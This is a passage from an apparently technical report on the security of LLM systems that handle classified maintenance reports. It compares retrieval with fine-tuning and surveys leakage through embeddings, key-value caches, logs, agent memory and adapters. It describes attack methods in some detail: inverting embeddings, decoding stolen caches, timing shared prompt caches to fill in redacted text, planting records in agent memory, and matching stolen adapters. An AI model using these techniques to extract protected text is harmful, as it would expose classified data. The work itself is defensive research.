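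An engineer with permission for three compartments would need three adapters at once. Software can add them together, but each was trained without the others, so they may interfere, and none has learned from reports in two compartments side by side. The alternative is an adapter for each combination of compartments. Twelve compartments have

2¹² − 1 = 4,095

possible combinations. All those adapters would fit in 344 gigabytes, which is cheap, but training them would be expensive. Each compartment belongs to 2,048 of the combinations, so the laboratory would have to train on every report 2,048 times as often as for a single adapter. Full fine-tuning would also need 573 terabytes of storage.

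The laboratory wouldn't need an adapter for every possible combination of permissions, because 200 users can have at most 200 different sets, and many users would share a set. But if need to know varied from report to report, almost every user might need a personal adapter, and each change of assignment could mean training another. The laboratory would also have to classify, store and protect every adapter. Separate adapters are therefore realistic for a few stable groups of readers, while retrieval can handle permissions that differ for each person and change every week.

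### A comparison on leaked diplomatic cables

A laboratory might accept these drawbacks if fine-tuning worked much better. One direct comparison used the US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published. According to *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), the collection holds 251,287 cables with seven sensitivity labels, such as Confidential and Secret, which officials assigned when they wrote the cables.

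*Retrieval Augmented Classification for Confidential Documents* (Chang, Kailasa and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of identifying confidential documents in this collection: fine-tuning a model on labelled cables, and retrieving similar labelled cables for an unchanged model to use when judging a new one. It tests both methods on the original collection, in which some labels were much more common than others, and on a version balanced by adding examples.

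They reported accuracy and F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that really are confidential) with recall (the share of confidential documents that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 matters here because accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of documents were unclassified, a system that labeled every document unclassified would be 90% accurate without identifying any classified ones.

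Retrieval reached about 96% accuracy on both versions of the data, and an F1 of up to 94% with suitable prompts. Fine-tuning reached an F1 of 90% when trained on the balanced data and 88% when trained on the original data. Chang and colleagues concluded that retrieval matched fine-tuning on balanced data and was more stable on unbalanced data. The 94% came from the best-performing prompts, so prompt choice may explain part of retrieval's four-point lead. The cables had also been public for years, so the base model may already have learned from some of them.

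The researchers also argue that retrieval reduces leakage from the weights. This follows from the design, since retrieval doesn't train the model on the cables, but accuracy and F1 don't measure how much an attacker could extract from either system. The task would also hide leakage through answers, because a system that outputs only one of seven labels reveals at most log₂(7), or about 2.8 bits, per document. A system that answers engineers' questions may output whole paragraphs. The study therefore weakens the case for fine-tuning a model to sort documents, but it provides little evidence about the security of a system that discusses their contents.

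### Withdrawing a report

Another advantage of retrieval, according to Chang and colleagues, is that the store can change immediately, while a fine-tuned model usually needs retraining. This matters most to a laboratory when it has to remove something. Suppose officials decide that report 4,217 should never have been in the system. An administrator can delete it from the store and the index, then search for a few of its sentences to confirm that nothing comes back. The job could take minutes, and the other 9,999 reports stay available.

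With an adapter, the laboratory has to stop using the adapter file and retrain without the withdrawn report. Using the earlier figures, retraining takes another 300 updates, followed by new tests and a new classification decision. The laboratory also has to find and destroy every checkpoint and backup of the old adapter. If it withdrew one report a week, it would repeat this process 52 times a year. It could retrain monthly instead, but people would then keep using a model trained on a withdrawn report for up to a month.

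If the laboratory split the store and trained 20 adapters on 500 reports each, it would have to retrain only one of them, which would take a twentieth of the work, though no adapter would learn from more than 500 reports. Other methods adjust finished weights to suppress particular information. They can be much faster than retraining, but the laboratory would then have to show that the information was gone.

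Deleting a report from a store isn't perfect either. People may have already read answers based on it, and if 50 other reports describe the same fault in Pump 14, the system will still find the fault. Logs and caches may also keep copies of the deleted text. But an administrator can search for those reports and copies and remove them one by one.

Changes short of deletion are also easier with retrieval than with fine-tuning. If an engineer moves to another building, the laboratory edits one entry in the directory, and the next search leaves out the old building's reports. With fine-tuning, the engineer has to switch to an adapter that matches the new permissions, if the laboratory has trained one. If officials raise a report from Secret to Top Secret, a laboratory using retrieval relabels the report and its five passages. An adapter trained on that report might now contain Top Secret information,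 so the laboratory would have to protect the whole file as Top Secret. People with only Secret clearances could not use the adapter again until the laboratory retrained it without the report.

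## What retrieval leaves behind in caches, logs and indexes

Logs and caches may still hold the contents of report 4,217 after the laboratory deletes it from its document store and index. The weights are unchanged, but anyone who obtains the logs or caches may learn what the report contained.

The table lists the data a retrieval system typically writes as it runs. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved when the program fails. Telemetry is the stream of measurements that software sends to its operators or vendor. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, and some save notes for later tasks. How long the data is kept and who can access it depend on settings, so a laboratory would have to check its own.

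| What the system writes | How long it lasts | Who can usually reach it | How much of the reports it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding index | As long as the system runs, and longer in backups | Database administrators | Everything, if it includes the text; otherwise much of the meaning and some exact wording |
| Key-value cache | Seconds to hours in memory, longer on a drive | System administrators; other users indirectly, if they share it | Nearly all of the input, to someone with the weights |
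| Prompt and answer logs | Months or years | Administrators, auditors and security staff | Questions and paraphrases, sometimes whole passages |
| Crash dumps and telemetry | Until someone deletes them | Engineers, sometimes the vendor | For dumps, whatever was in memory; for telemetry, anything from timings to whole prompts |
| Agents' saved notes | Until someone deletes them | Any later task that can search them | Selected facts, often from several reports |
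| Documents drafted from answers | Often years | Anyone who receives a copy | Paraphrases and quotations |

### Recovering text from embeddings

If an index includes the passages' text, anyone who steals it can read them. A laboratory could keep the text elsewhere and store only the embeddings in the index, but this protects the reports only if nobody can reconstruct the text from the embeddings. Each embedding in the fictional index is more than three times the size of its passage, so it is large enough to hold the whole text.

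Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. A second model then corrects the guess by comparing its embedding with the target, for up to 50 rounds. This method recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. With a commercial embedding model from OpenAI, it exactly recovered 61% of passages of about that length, but only 8% when they averaged 81 tokens. The laboratory's passages have about 260 tokens, so exact recovery would probably be rare. Partial recovery can still be damaging. On short extracts from hospital notes, the attack reproduced 26% exactly but got 89% of the full names right.

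Text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes applied the same method to two more recent commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With only five rounds of correction, the attack on the more vulnerable model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitalization. They suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health requests easier to recover. If so, maintenance reports that follow a template could also be easier to recover. They did not measure how often names and numbers survived in the inexact reconstructions.

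These attacks require a separate inversion model for each embedding model, trained on millions of examples. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, avoided that by having an ordinary language model propose words and keeping those that brought the text's embedding closest to the target. They tested this on the opening 32 tokens of Enron emails and used GPT-4 to check whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. It flagged leaks in 82% to 92% of them, depending on the embedding model. This test was lenient, and much of the wording was garbled, but one reconstruction correctly revealed that someone had been promoted to "MD". Each email took 30 seconds on one processor. At that rate, an attacker could work through all 50,000 embeddings in the laboratory's index in about 17 days, though longer passages might take more time.

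The reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. If the laboratory uses a public embedding model, the attacker can download it. Keeping the model secret does not fully protect the texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without needing embeddings of the same text from both models. For some pairs of models, they then extracted information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 emails.

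The translation needs a large collection of stolen embeddings. In one test with 10,000, the translated embedding was closest to the correct match only 1% of the time. With 50,000, the size of the laboratory's index, it was closest 81% of the time. Results were much less reliable on medical records, which differed greatly from the training text, and for some pairs of models accuracy was again about 1%.

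Adding random noise to the embeddings no longer looks like a practical defence. In 2023, Morris and colleagues found that a small amount cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while barely affecting search. Zhang and colleagues later reported that their own method still worked about as well at the same noise level, and that enough noise to weaken it also made the search useless. A classifier deciding whether bare embeddings "reveal" the reports therefore has good evidence that they do, at least for short passages. The evidence is weaker for passages as long as the laboratory's, but marking the index below the level of the reports would still be hard to justify.

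### Why operators keep and share large caches

Suppose an engineer has questions about a 50,000-word operating manual, and the software puts the whole manual into the model's input, about 65,000 tokens. The fictional model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, so the key-value cache takes up

65,000 × 80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 21.3 gigabytes.

The manual itself is 300 kilobytes of text. The cache is worth keeping because computing it is expensive. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads, so this one needs about

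2 × 70 billion × 65,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ operations

before it can write the first word of an answer. Processors that together manage 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about nine seconds. If the cache is still there for the next question, the model can skip nearly all of that work. If 30 engineers consult the manual on the same morning, sharing one cache avoids 29 repeats of the calculation and up to 618 gigabytes of duplicate copies.

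Operators therefore have a reason to share caches between users, and to move them to a drive when the processors' memory fills up. Restricting each cache to one user's session makes reuse much rarer and increases memory use, according to *CachePrune* (2026). *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators almost always store caches and send them between machines unencrypted, because encrypting so much data would slow the service down.

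### Reconstructing the input from a cache

Someone with the model's weights can decode the numbers in a cache back into text by trial and error. Suppose an attacker has worked out the words "Pump 14 lost pressure after the". The attacker runs a copy of the model with each plausible next token and compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one. When "gasket" produces a match, the attacker adds it to the text and moves on to the next token. Trying the likeliest tokens first makes the search fast.

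Luo and colleagues tried to recover 1,000 real chatbot conversations from the caches of models with one to eight billion weights. With the exact weights and some practice on known inputs, they recovered the conversations almost completely from the cache of a single layer. They also attacked a fine-tuned model using only the public weights of its base model. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, these reconstructions scored 0.89 from the first layer's cache but only 0.26 from a middle layer's. The attack failed when they used an unrelated model's weights.

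Retrieval keeps the laboratory's weights identical to the developer's, as the laboratory wants, but if those weights are public, anyone who steals a cache can also get the weights needed to read it. Secret fine-tuned weights would give a cache some protection, though the first-layer result suggests that this protection is unreliable.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such attacks to work. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, for standard models, two different inputs almost never produce the same internal state. If *r*(*s*) is the model's final internal state after reading the text *s*, then

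*s* ≠ *s′* ⟹ *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*s′*)

with probability one over the random starting weights, and ordinary training preserves this. The state therefore identifies the text uniquely, although finding that text could still be impractical. When Nikolaou and colleagues had the states for every token at one layer, they recovered all of their test prompts exactly. Those prompts were only 10 or 20 tokens long.

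In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a much longer input, a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100. Without the weights, they trained a separate model to translate internal states into text, and it scored 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. A laboratory that records internal states to check whether its model is behaving safely should therefore treat those recordings as copies of the input, even though they may contain no readable words.

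Luo and colleagues propose a defence that scrambles the cache with secret keys but still lets the model compute with it. In their tests, it reduced the reconstructions to noise and usually slowed the model by less than 1%. Encrypting the whole drive is simpler and protects the cache if someone steals the drive, but it does not stop an administrator of the running machine from reading the memory. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, points out that a near-zero reconstruction score means little unless the attack works on the unprotected system, so a laboratory should also check what a defence was tested against. None of these measures prevents the model from quoting a passage in its answer.

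### What response times reveal about shared caches

Users who share a cache can learn about each other's inputs without seeing the cache's contents. If one person's input begins with the same text as another's recent input, the model reuses the stored results and starts answering sooner. An attacker can therefore guess how another user's input begins, send that text and time the response.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 commercial services reused cached prompts and shared those caches between customers. In September and October 2024, they sent each service a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have used. They then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a different account and measured the time to the first token, which is shorter when a service reuses a cache. They compared 250 such timings with 250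 for entirely new prompts. Eight companies were reusing caches, and seven of them shared at least one model's cache between unrelated customers. At least five made changes after Gu and colleagues told them.

The test confirms a guess, which is much easier than discovering unknown text. The signal faded as prompts became shorter than about 1,000 tokens, and Gu and colleagues could not extract other people's prompts one token at a time. Each attempt also put the attacker's own text into the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements. Luo and colleagues note that common software stores tokens in blocks of 16, so the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are

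100,000¹⁶ = 10⁸⁰

possible blocks.

But a maintenance report is far more predictable than that. Suppose someone has a long report with only the pump number blacked out, near the beginning, and the plant has 40 pumps, so there are 40 numbers to try. Because reuse stops at the first mismatch, a wrong number makes the model process almost the entire report again, while the right one speeds up the response. In principle, a user could fill in the redaction without permission to read the original, even if the system checks permissions perfectly before each search. The user would have to place the text exactly where it appeared in the other person's input. That is difficult if the software writes the opening of every prompt, but easier if users can upload documents or call the model directly.

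*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of the leak depends on the length of the matching text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware, so it is hard to predict how well this would work on a particular system. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now separate caches by account or organisation, and investigates whether a gateway that forwards many customers' requests under shared credentials undoes this separation. The same problem could arise inside a laboratory if its chat software sends all 200 users' questions through one service account, because the model server may then treat them as a single customer.

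Giving every user a separate cache closes this channel, but *Mirage* (2026) notes that it also gives up the savings from shared text. A laboratory could instead share a cache only among people with permission to read everything in it. Timing could then reveal that a colleague had recently opened the manual, but it could not reveal the contents of a restricted report.

### Deleting logs and keeping them

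Logs can be read without decoding. The laboratory's users get a million answers in a working year. If the log keeps the five passages retrieved for each answer, it grows by a billion words in that time, or six gigabytes, 100 times the size of the document store. It probably ends up containing most of the reports, in a file without the store's permission labels. Even if the log kept only the questions, a foreign intelligence service that read it would learn which pumps worry the engineers.

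This is a good reason to delete logs quickly, but security staff would also use them to notice a script asking 10,000 questions to copy the store. After a leak, the logs may be the only evidence of which reports a suspect saw. Under the US Federal Records Act, agencies also generally can't destroy records without a disposal schedule approved by the National Archives. A conversation that led someone to shut down a crane could well be a record, while a cache that the software can rebuild from the reports is much less likely to need keeping.

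The laboratory can ease the conflict by logging less text. A log entry could hold the user's name, the time, the question, the answer and the ID numbers of the five passages. At eight bytes each, the numbers take up 40 bytes, compared with 6,000 for the passages. The log would still be classified, because the questions and answers are sensitive, but it would no longer contain a second copy of the store. If the laboratory later withdrew a report, investigators would need a sealed copy to see what its passage numbers referred to.

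Agents' notes are harder to manage because agents write them to reuse later. Suppose an agent working for an engineer with wide permissions reads two reports and notes that "Pumps 14 and 22 fail after gasket changes". If it saves the note in shared memory, an agent working for someone else may find it, and that person learns the fact without passing the permission check on either report. Withdrawing the reports doesn't remove the note. Xu and colleagues include agent memory among the stores that a secure system has to protect, and list several attacks that plant records in it to influence an agent's later actions.

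The laboratory could give each note the highest classification and every access restriction of the material the agent had read, and apply the same permission check when another agent searches for it. An agent that reads widely would then produce notes that hardly anyone may use. The laboratory should also record each note's source reports, so that an administrator can find the note if one of them is withdrawn. People who draft documents from answers need the same record, because they have to mark the documents to match the underlying reports.

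### When a trace leaves the classified system

Any traces that retrieval leaves in caches, logs and indexes need the same level of protection as the reports they came from, or a higher level if together they reveal more than the individual reports do. The weights file, which retrieval doesn't change, can be an exception.

On an isolated classified network, an attacker needs an insider's account throughout a timing attack, but needs inside access only once to get a copy of an index or cache out. The attacker can then decode it anywhere, even years later. Staff may also send a copy out themselves while trying to fix a fault.

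Suppose the retrieval software keeps crashing, and the vendor asks the laboratory for diagnostic files, which include a crash dump. A reviewer searches them for "Pump 14" and for classification markings, finds nothing and approves the transfer. But a text search can't find a passage stored as a key-value cache or an embedding. If the dump contains a classified passage in either form, the laboratory has sent classified information to people without clearances. The vendor may have copied the file to several engineers and a backup service before anyone notices, and the laboratory would have to track down every copy. If the vendor also trains models on support data, the information could reach new weights.

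A vendor update mostly moves data into the classified system, but the new version may turn on detailed logging, write caches to a drive or share caches between users by default. The technician who installs it may take away a log to show that the update worked. Replacing the embedding model also requires a new index, and the old one remains readable until someone deletes it. After every update, the laboratory should recheck the logging and cache settings and look for files left by the old version.

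The safest way to handle a support ticket is to send the vendor nothing from the classified system. A laboratory that uses retrieval can install the same software and base model on an unclassified machine, load made-up reports of similar length and try to reproduce the crash. If it succeeds, it can send the vendor all the diagnostic files from that machine. A laboratory with a fine-tuned model can try the same test with the base model, but if the fault appears only with the fine-tuned weights, it has to find a vendor engineer with a clearance or solve the problem itself.

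## Where learning from context becomes a change to the model

Reading a report doesn't change a retrieval system's stored weights, which is the argument for releasing them. But while the report is in its input, the model can answer questions about Pump 14 that it couldn't answer before. Researchers have shown that this change in behaviour is mathematically equivalent to a temporary edit to the weights. Engineers can also save what a model takes from a document as a cache, an adapter or a new set of weights. It is unclear from the official definitions which of these count as changing the model.

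### Reading a context as adding a matrix

Attention is the part of a language model that lets one token draw on earlier ones. For each token *i* in the context, the model computes a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, the two lists of numbers that the key-value cache stores. The token that the model is currently processing has a query, *q*. In a simplified version called linear attention, the model multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results. Since each match is a single number, the sum can be regrouped:

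Σ *v*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *q*) = (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ) *q*.

Here *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ is the table of numbers, or matrix, that results from multiplying every number in *v*ᵢ by every number in *k*ᵢ. Suppose the context has two tokens, with *k*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₁ = (2, 0), *k*₂ = (0, 1) and *v*₂ = (0, 3), and the query is *q* = (1, 1). Both keys match the query with a score of 1, so the left side is

1 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 3) = (2, 3).

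On the right side, *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). Their sum, *S*, has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and multiplying it by (1, 1) also gives (2, 3).

If a layer's stored weights are a matrix *W* of the same shape as *S*, then *Wq* + *Sq* = (*W* + *S*)*q*. Reading the context therefore acts like adding *S* to the weights, much as an adapter adds *BA*. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network sets the "fast weights" of another.

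They also pointed out that such a matrix has limited capacity; the one in the example can store only two tokens without mixing them. If a third token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 1), a query equal to the first key returns (2.6, 0.6) instead of (2, 0). Anyone who knew the third token's key and value could subtract its contribution exactly. In a deep model, though, subtracting a passage this way would leave traces, because the keys and values of later tokens already reflect it.

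Most language models use softmax attention, which turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. In the two-token example, each token gets half, so the output is (1, 1.5). Doubling the query to (2, 2) leaves the shares equal and the output the same, whereas any fixed matrix would double the output. So no single matrix can replace the context for every query, and the model has to keep the keys and values.

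Some large models use relatives of linear attention in part of their design. Kimi Linear is one, according to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025). In such layers, a matrix like *S* actually exists in memory while the model runs, but it is separate from the weights file, and the software can erase it after each question.

### An update that nobody stores

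Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that also covers softmax attention. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. Let *W* be the first matrix of weights in that small network. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention layer's output for a token *x* alone, and *A*(*C*, *x*) its output when the model can also read a context *C*. In the simplest case, the block gives the same output without the context if someone adds to *W* the matrix

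Δ*W* = *W* (*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)) *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖².

We can check this by multiplying *W* + Δ*W* by *A*(*x*). The product *A*(*x*)ᵀ*A*(*x*) cancels the ‖*A*(*x*)‖² in the denominator, which leaves *W A*(*C*, *x*), the result with the context present. The update has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. In a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, the block outputs computed with the context and the original weights differed by about 0.000001 from those computed with the updated weights and no context.

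*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to a block modelled on Google's Gemma. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to other token positions and blocks, but leaves models trained on language for future work.

A model still does not rewrite its weights when it reads. Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never computes the update. The update also differs from token to token. For example, suppose *W* passes its input through unchanged, and reading a report moves the attention output for one token from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The formula gives a Δ*W* with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). For a second token, the report moves the output from (0, 1) to (3, 1). Applying the first token's update to the second leaves it at (0, 1), as if the model had never read the report. The second token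 needs its own update, with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0).

The theorem also holds for a block with random, untrained weights, so it describes how such a block responds to any input and doesn't show that the block has learned anything.

Dherin and colleagues went on to build an update that someone could store. They calculated the exact updates for a set of sample tokens and fitted one fixed matrix, a "thought patch", to all of them. In a single-layer transformer trained on regression, the patch came closer to the effect of the real context as the sample grew from 1 token to 100, even for tokens outside the sample. The patch is still an approximation, but if the laboratory made one from a maintenance report and saved it, it would have a file of weights derived from a Secret document.

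### Whether in-context learning is gradient descent

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up facts or skills from its input. Some researchers claim that the model does this by running the same procedure as training inside its own calculations. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) argues this for linear attention on regression tasks.

The core of the argument fits in a small example. The prompt contains two examples, *x* = 1 with *y* = 2 and *x* = 2 with *y* = 4, and asks for *y* when *x* = 3. A program that learns by gradient descent could start with the rule *y* = *wx* and *w* = 0. For the squared error, ½Σ(*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², one step with a learning rate of 0.2 gives

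*w* = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2,

so it predicts 6. Linear attention with the *x*ᵢ as keys, 0.2*y*ᵢ as values and 3 as the query gives

0.2 × 2 × (1 × 3) + 0.2 × 4 × (2 × 3) = 6.

The two calculations are the same sum in a different order. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, and found strong evidence that small attention-only transformers trained on regression learn to do this. Deeper ones used an accelerated version.

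The evidence is weaker for other models. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that, even on regression, transformers implement a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and so needs fewer steps. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) examines the larger gap between these small models and ordinary language models, which aren't trained on regression. One reason for doubt is that a gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order, while a language model's answers can depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the claim is partly a matter of algebra, because one can write any series of additions to a matrix as gradient steps on a suitably chosen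 loss.

Who is right makes little difference for classification. Whatever procedure the model follows while it reads, the results are in temporary memory. Erasing that memory removes them, so the laboratory's problem starts only when somebody saves the results.

### Caches made by training

The simplest thing to save is an ordinary key-value cache, but for the 50,000-word operating manual it takes up 21.3 gigabytes. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a smaller replacement. They start with the cache for the first few hundred or few thousand tokens of the text, then train its keys and values while keeping all the model's weights frozen.

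The model reads chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens and writes questions and answers about them to use as training material. Training adjusts the small cache until the model assigns nearly the same probabilities to each next word with the cache alone as it does with the chunk in its input. On long documents, these trained caches, called "cartridges", matched the quality of ordinary reading with 38.6 times less memory, and the system could produce up to 26.4 times as much text per second. Training one for an eight-billion-weight model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors.

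A saving of that size would shrink the manual's cache to about 550 megabytes, still over 1,800 times the size of the manual's text. Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained cartridges only to predict the original text. These answered varied questions badly, but they memorised the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than an ordinary cache. A laboratory should therefore assume that a trained cache can hold its source word for word.

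A single cartridge for a whole collection also makes it hard to withdraw a document, because changing one document means retraining the whole cartridge. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) gave each document its own cartridge and tested the approach with five-way multiple-choice questions on 20 fictional patient records. With all 20 cartridges loaded, accuracy was 26.0% if they had been trained separately, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and 77.8% if they had been trained together so that the model learned to ignore irrelevant ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues had successfully combined separately trained cartridges, but only in pairs.

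Hardalov and colleagues also loaded random subsets of the cartridges. Accuracy was 78% to 87% on questions whose cartridge was present and 27% to 31% when it was missing. The model scored 37.5% with no documents, so the other cartridges did not help it answer questions about the missing record. This is good evidence that deleting a document's cartridge removes most of what the system learned from the document, but weaker evidence that it removes everything, because the cartridges were trained together and multiple-choice questions would not detect small traces.

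With separate cartridges, the laboratory could check permissions before loading each one, as it does with passages. The main drawback would be storage. At one-twentieth of the ordinary size, a cartridge for one 1,000-word report would take up 21.3 megabytes, and all 10,000 cartridges would take up 213 gigabytes, more than the base model.

Heavy compression loses details. When caches shrank from half the ordinary size to a hundredth of it, accuracy on questions about company accounts fell from 62.7% to 23.0%, while the score on patient records fell only from 81.1% to 77.3%. Figures in tables seem to disappear before the general content. But without the document, the model answered only 2.9% of the accounting questions correctly, so the smallest caches still held some of the numbers.

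### Context distillation

Eyuboglu and colleagues borrowed their training goal from context distillation, an older technique that usually changes weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the document in its input. Another copy, the student, does not, and training adjusts the student until it responds as the teacher does. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the goal as

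minimise KL( *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ‖ *p*′(*y* | *x*) ),

where *c* is the document, *x* a question, *y* an answer, *p* the teacher's probabilities and *p*′ the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the question is which pump lost pressure. The teacher has read the report and gives "Pump 14" a probability of 90%, while the student gives it 2%. If all other answers count as one alternative, the divergence is

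0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.98) ≈ 3.2.

Once training has raised the student's figure to 80%, the divergence is about 0.04. The student has learned the fact without training on the report's text. A reviewer who searched the training set for passages from the report might find none, but the training set's answers would be classified for the same reason as the report.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the student writes the answers itself, without the document, and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would have given them. The transfer is often incomplete. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and tasks, with contexts such as standing instructions and hints. If the weights had fully absorbed a context, supplying it again would have made no difference, but it still helped in some cases and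 turned correct answers into wrong ones in others. An incomplete transfer protects only the facts that didn't transfer, and the laboratory would have to find out which facts those were.

### Models that train while they read

Test-time training removes the usual separation between training a model and using it. In Tandon and colleagues' system, the model reads a batch of about 1,000 tokens, measures how well it predicted them, and takes a gradient step before it reads the next batch. A document of 128,000 tokens therefore causes about 128 updates. These updates change only some of the weights in the last quarter of the blocks, which amounts to 88 million weights in a model with 760 million.

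The purpose is speed. The model's attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the updated weights must store whatever it needs from earlier text. At 128,000 tokens, a version with three billion weights ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention and predicted text slightly better.

The test-time training model was much worse than the full-attention model at recalling details. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in long filler text and asked for it afterwards. At 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model found it 99% of the time and the test-time training model 6%. A model with the same short attention window but no test-time training found it 7% of the time, so the updates seem to have stored almost nothing about the key. That is mildly reassuring about what leftover weights might reveal, but the researchers only asked the model for the key. An attacker with the weights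 could also compare them with the originals or measure the probabilities of different guesses.

The original file on the drive does not change, so its hash still matches the developer's, but the copy in the processors' memory differs from it after the first update. The software has to reset that copy between documents. If it did not, the next engineer would be using weights changed by one of the previous engineer's reports. A crash dump or checkpoint taken after an update and before the reset could preserve the changed weights.

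*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proposes changing even less of the model. Updating all the weights on a long input is too slow, since a single step over 100,000 tokens takes about as much computation as generating 120,000. The proposed method computes the key-value cache once, keeps it fixed, and trains only the weights that produce the queries. The cache holds the document, and the changed weights affect how the model searches the cache.

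Some forms of test-time training may not be training in any useful sense. They update a small matrix *W* so that it turns each token's key into that token's value. If *W* starts at zero, one gradient step on ½‖*Wk*₁ − *v*₁‖² with a learning rate of 1 produces exactly *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ. A second step, on *k*₂ and *v*₂ from the earlier example, adds *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ and gives the same matrix *S* as linear attention. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that a broad class of these designs can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. An engineer could therefore correctly describe the same calculation as either training a model or reading a document.

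### Networks that turn a document into an adapter

Context distillation is slow because the laboratory has to repeat it for every document. Charakorn and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, to predict the result of distillation. The base model first reads the document. The hypernetwork then takes the numbers from each of the base model's layers and produces two thin matrices for that layer, without any gradient descent on the document. These matrices form a LoRA adapter of rank 8, or of higher rank if the document is long enough to need splitting.

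On short reading-comprehension passages, this took less than a second. Context distillation took about 40 seconds when aimed at a single known question and more than 100 seconds in its general form. With the adapter and no passage, a two-billion-weight model reached 82.5% of the score it got by reading the passage. In another test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in filler text, and the adapters stored it almost perfectly for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what the base model can read at once.

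Any adapter that works well will reveal facts from its document to anyone who can load it. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, made an adapter from a pasta recipe and asked the model which cheese the recipe used, without including the recipe in the prompt. The model correctly answered Pecorino Romano and could also reproduce the recipe with minor changes of wording. For a model with four billion weights, about 147,000 numbers determine the whole adapter. At two bytes each, they take up 295 kilobytes, roughly 49 times the size of one of the laboratory's reports.

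Some evidence suggests that adapters don't easily reveal the documents they were made from. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes sending a cloud service adapters made from private documents instead of the documents themselves. The researchers trained models on about 30,000 documents and their adapters to turn adapters back into text. The reconstructions were fluent but missed the key information, and the researchers concluded that recovering precise private details was extremely difficult. However, this attack tried to read the adapter's numbers directly, whereas Mansuri and colleagues loaded an adapter and asked questions, which is how adapters are meant to be used.

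The speed of these hypernetworks also creates a risk that outsiders could use them to test guesses about a classified document. Mansuri and colleagues note that the same document always produces the same adapter, and the hypernetwork they used is public. If a laboratory also used a public hypernetwork, a foreign service with a stolen adapter could convert a suspect report and compare the result with the stolen adapter. A match would be strong evidence that the report was genuine. If a pump number in the report were blacked out, the service could try all 40 possible numbers in under a minute to see which one produced a match.

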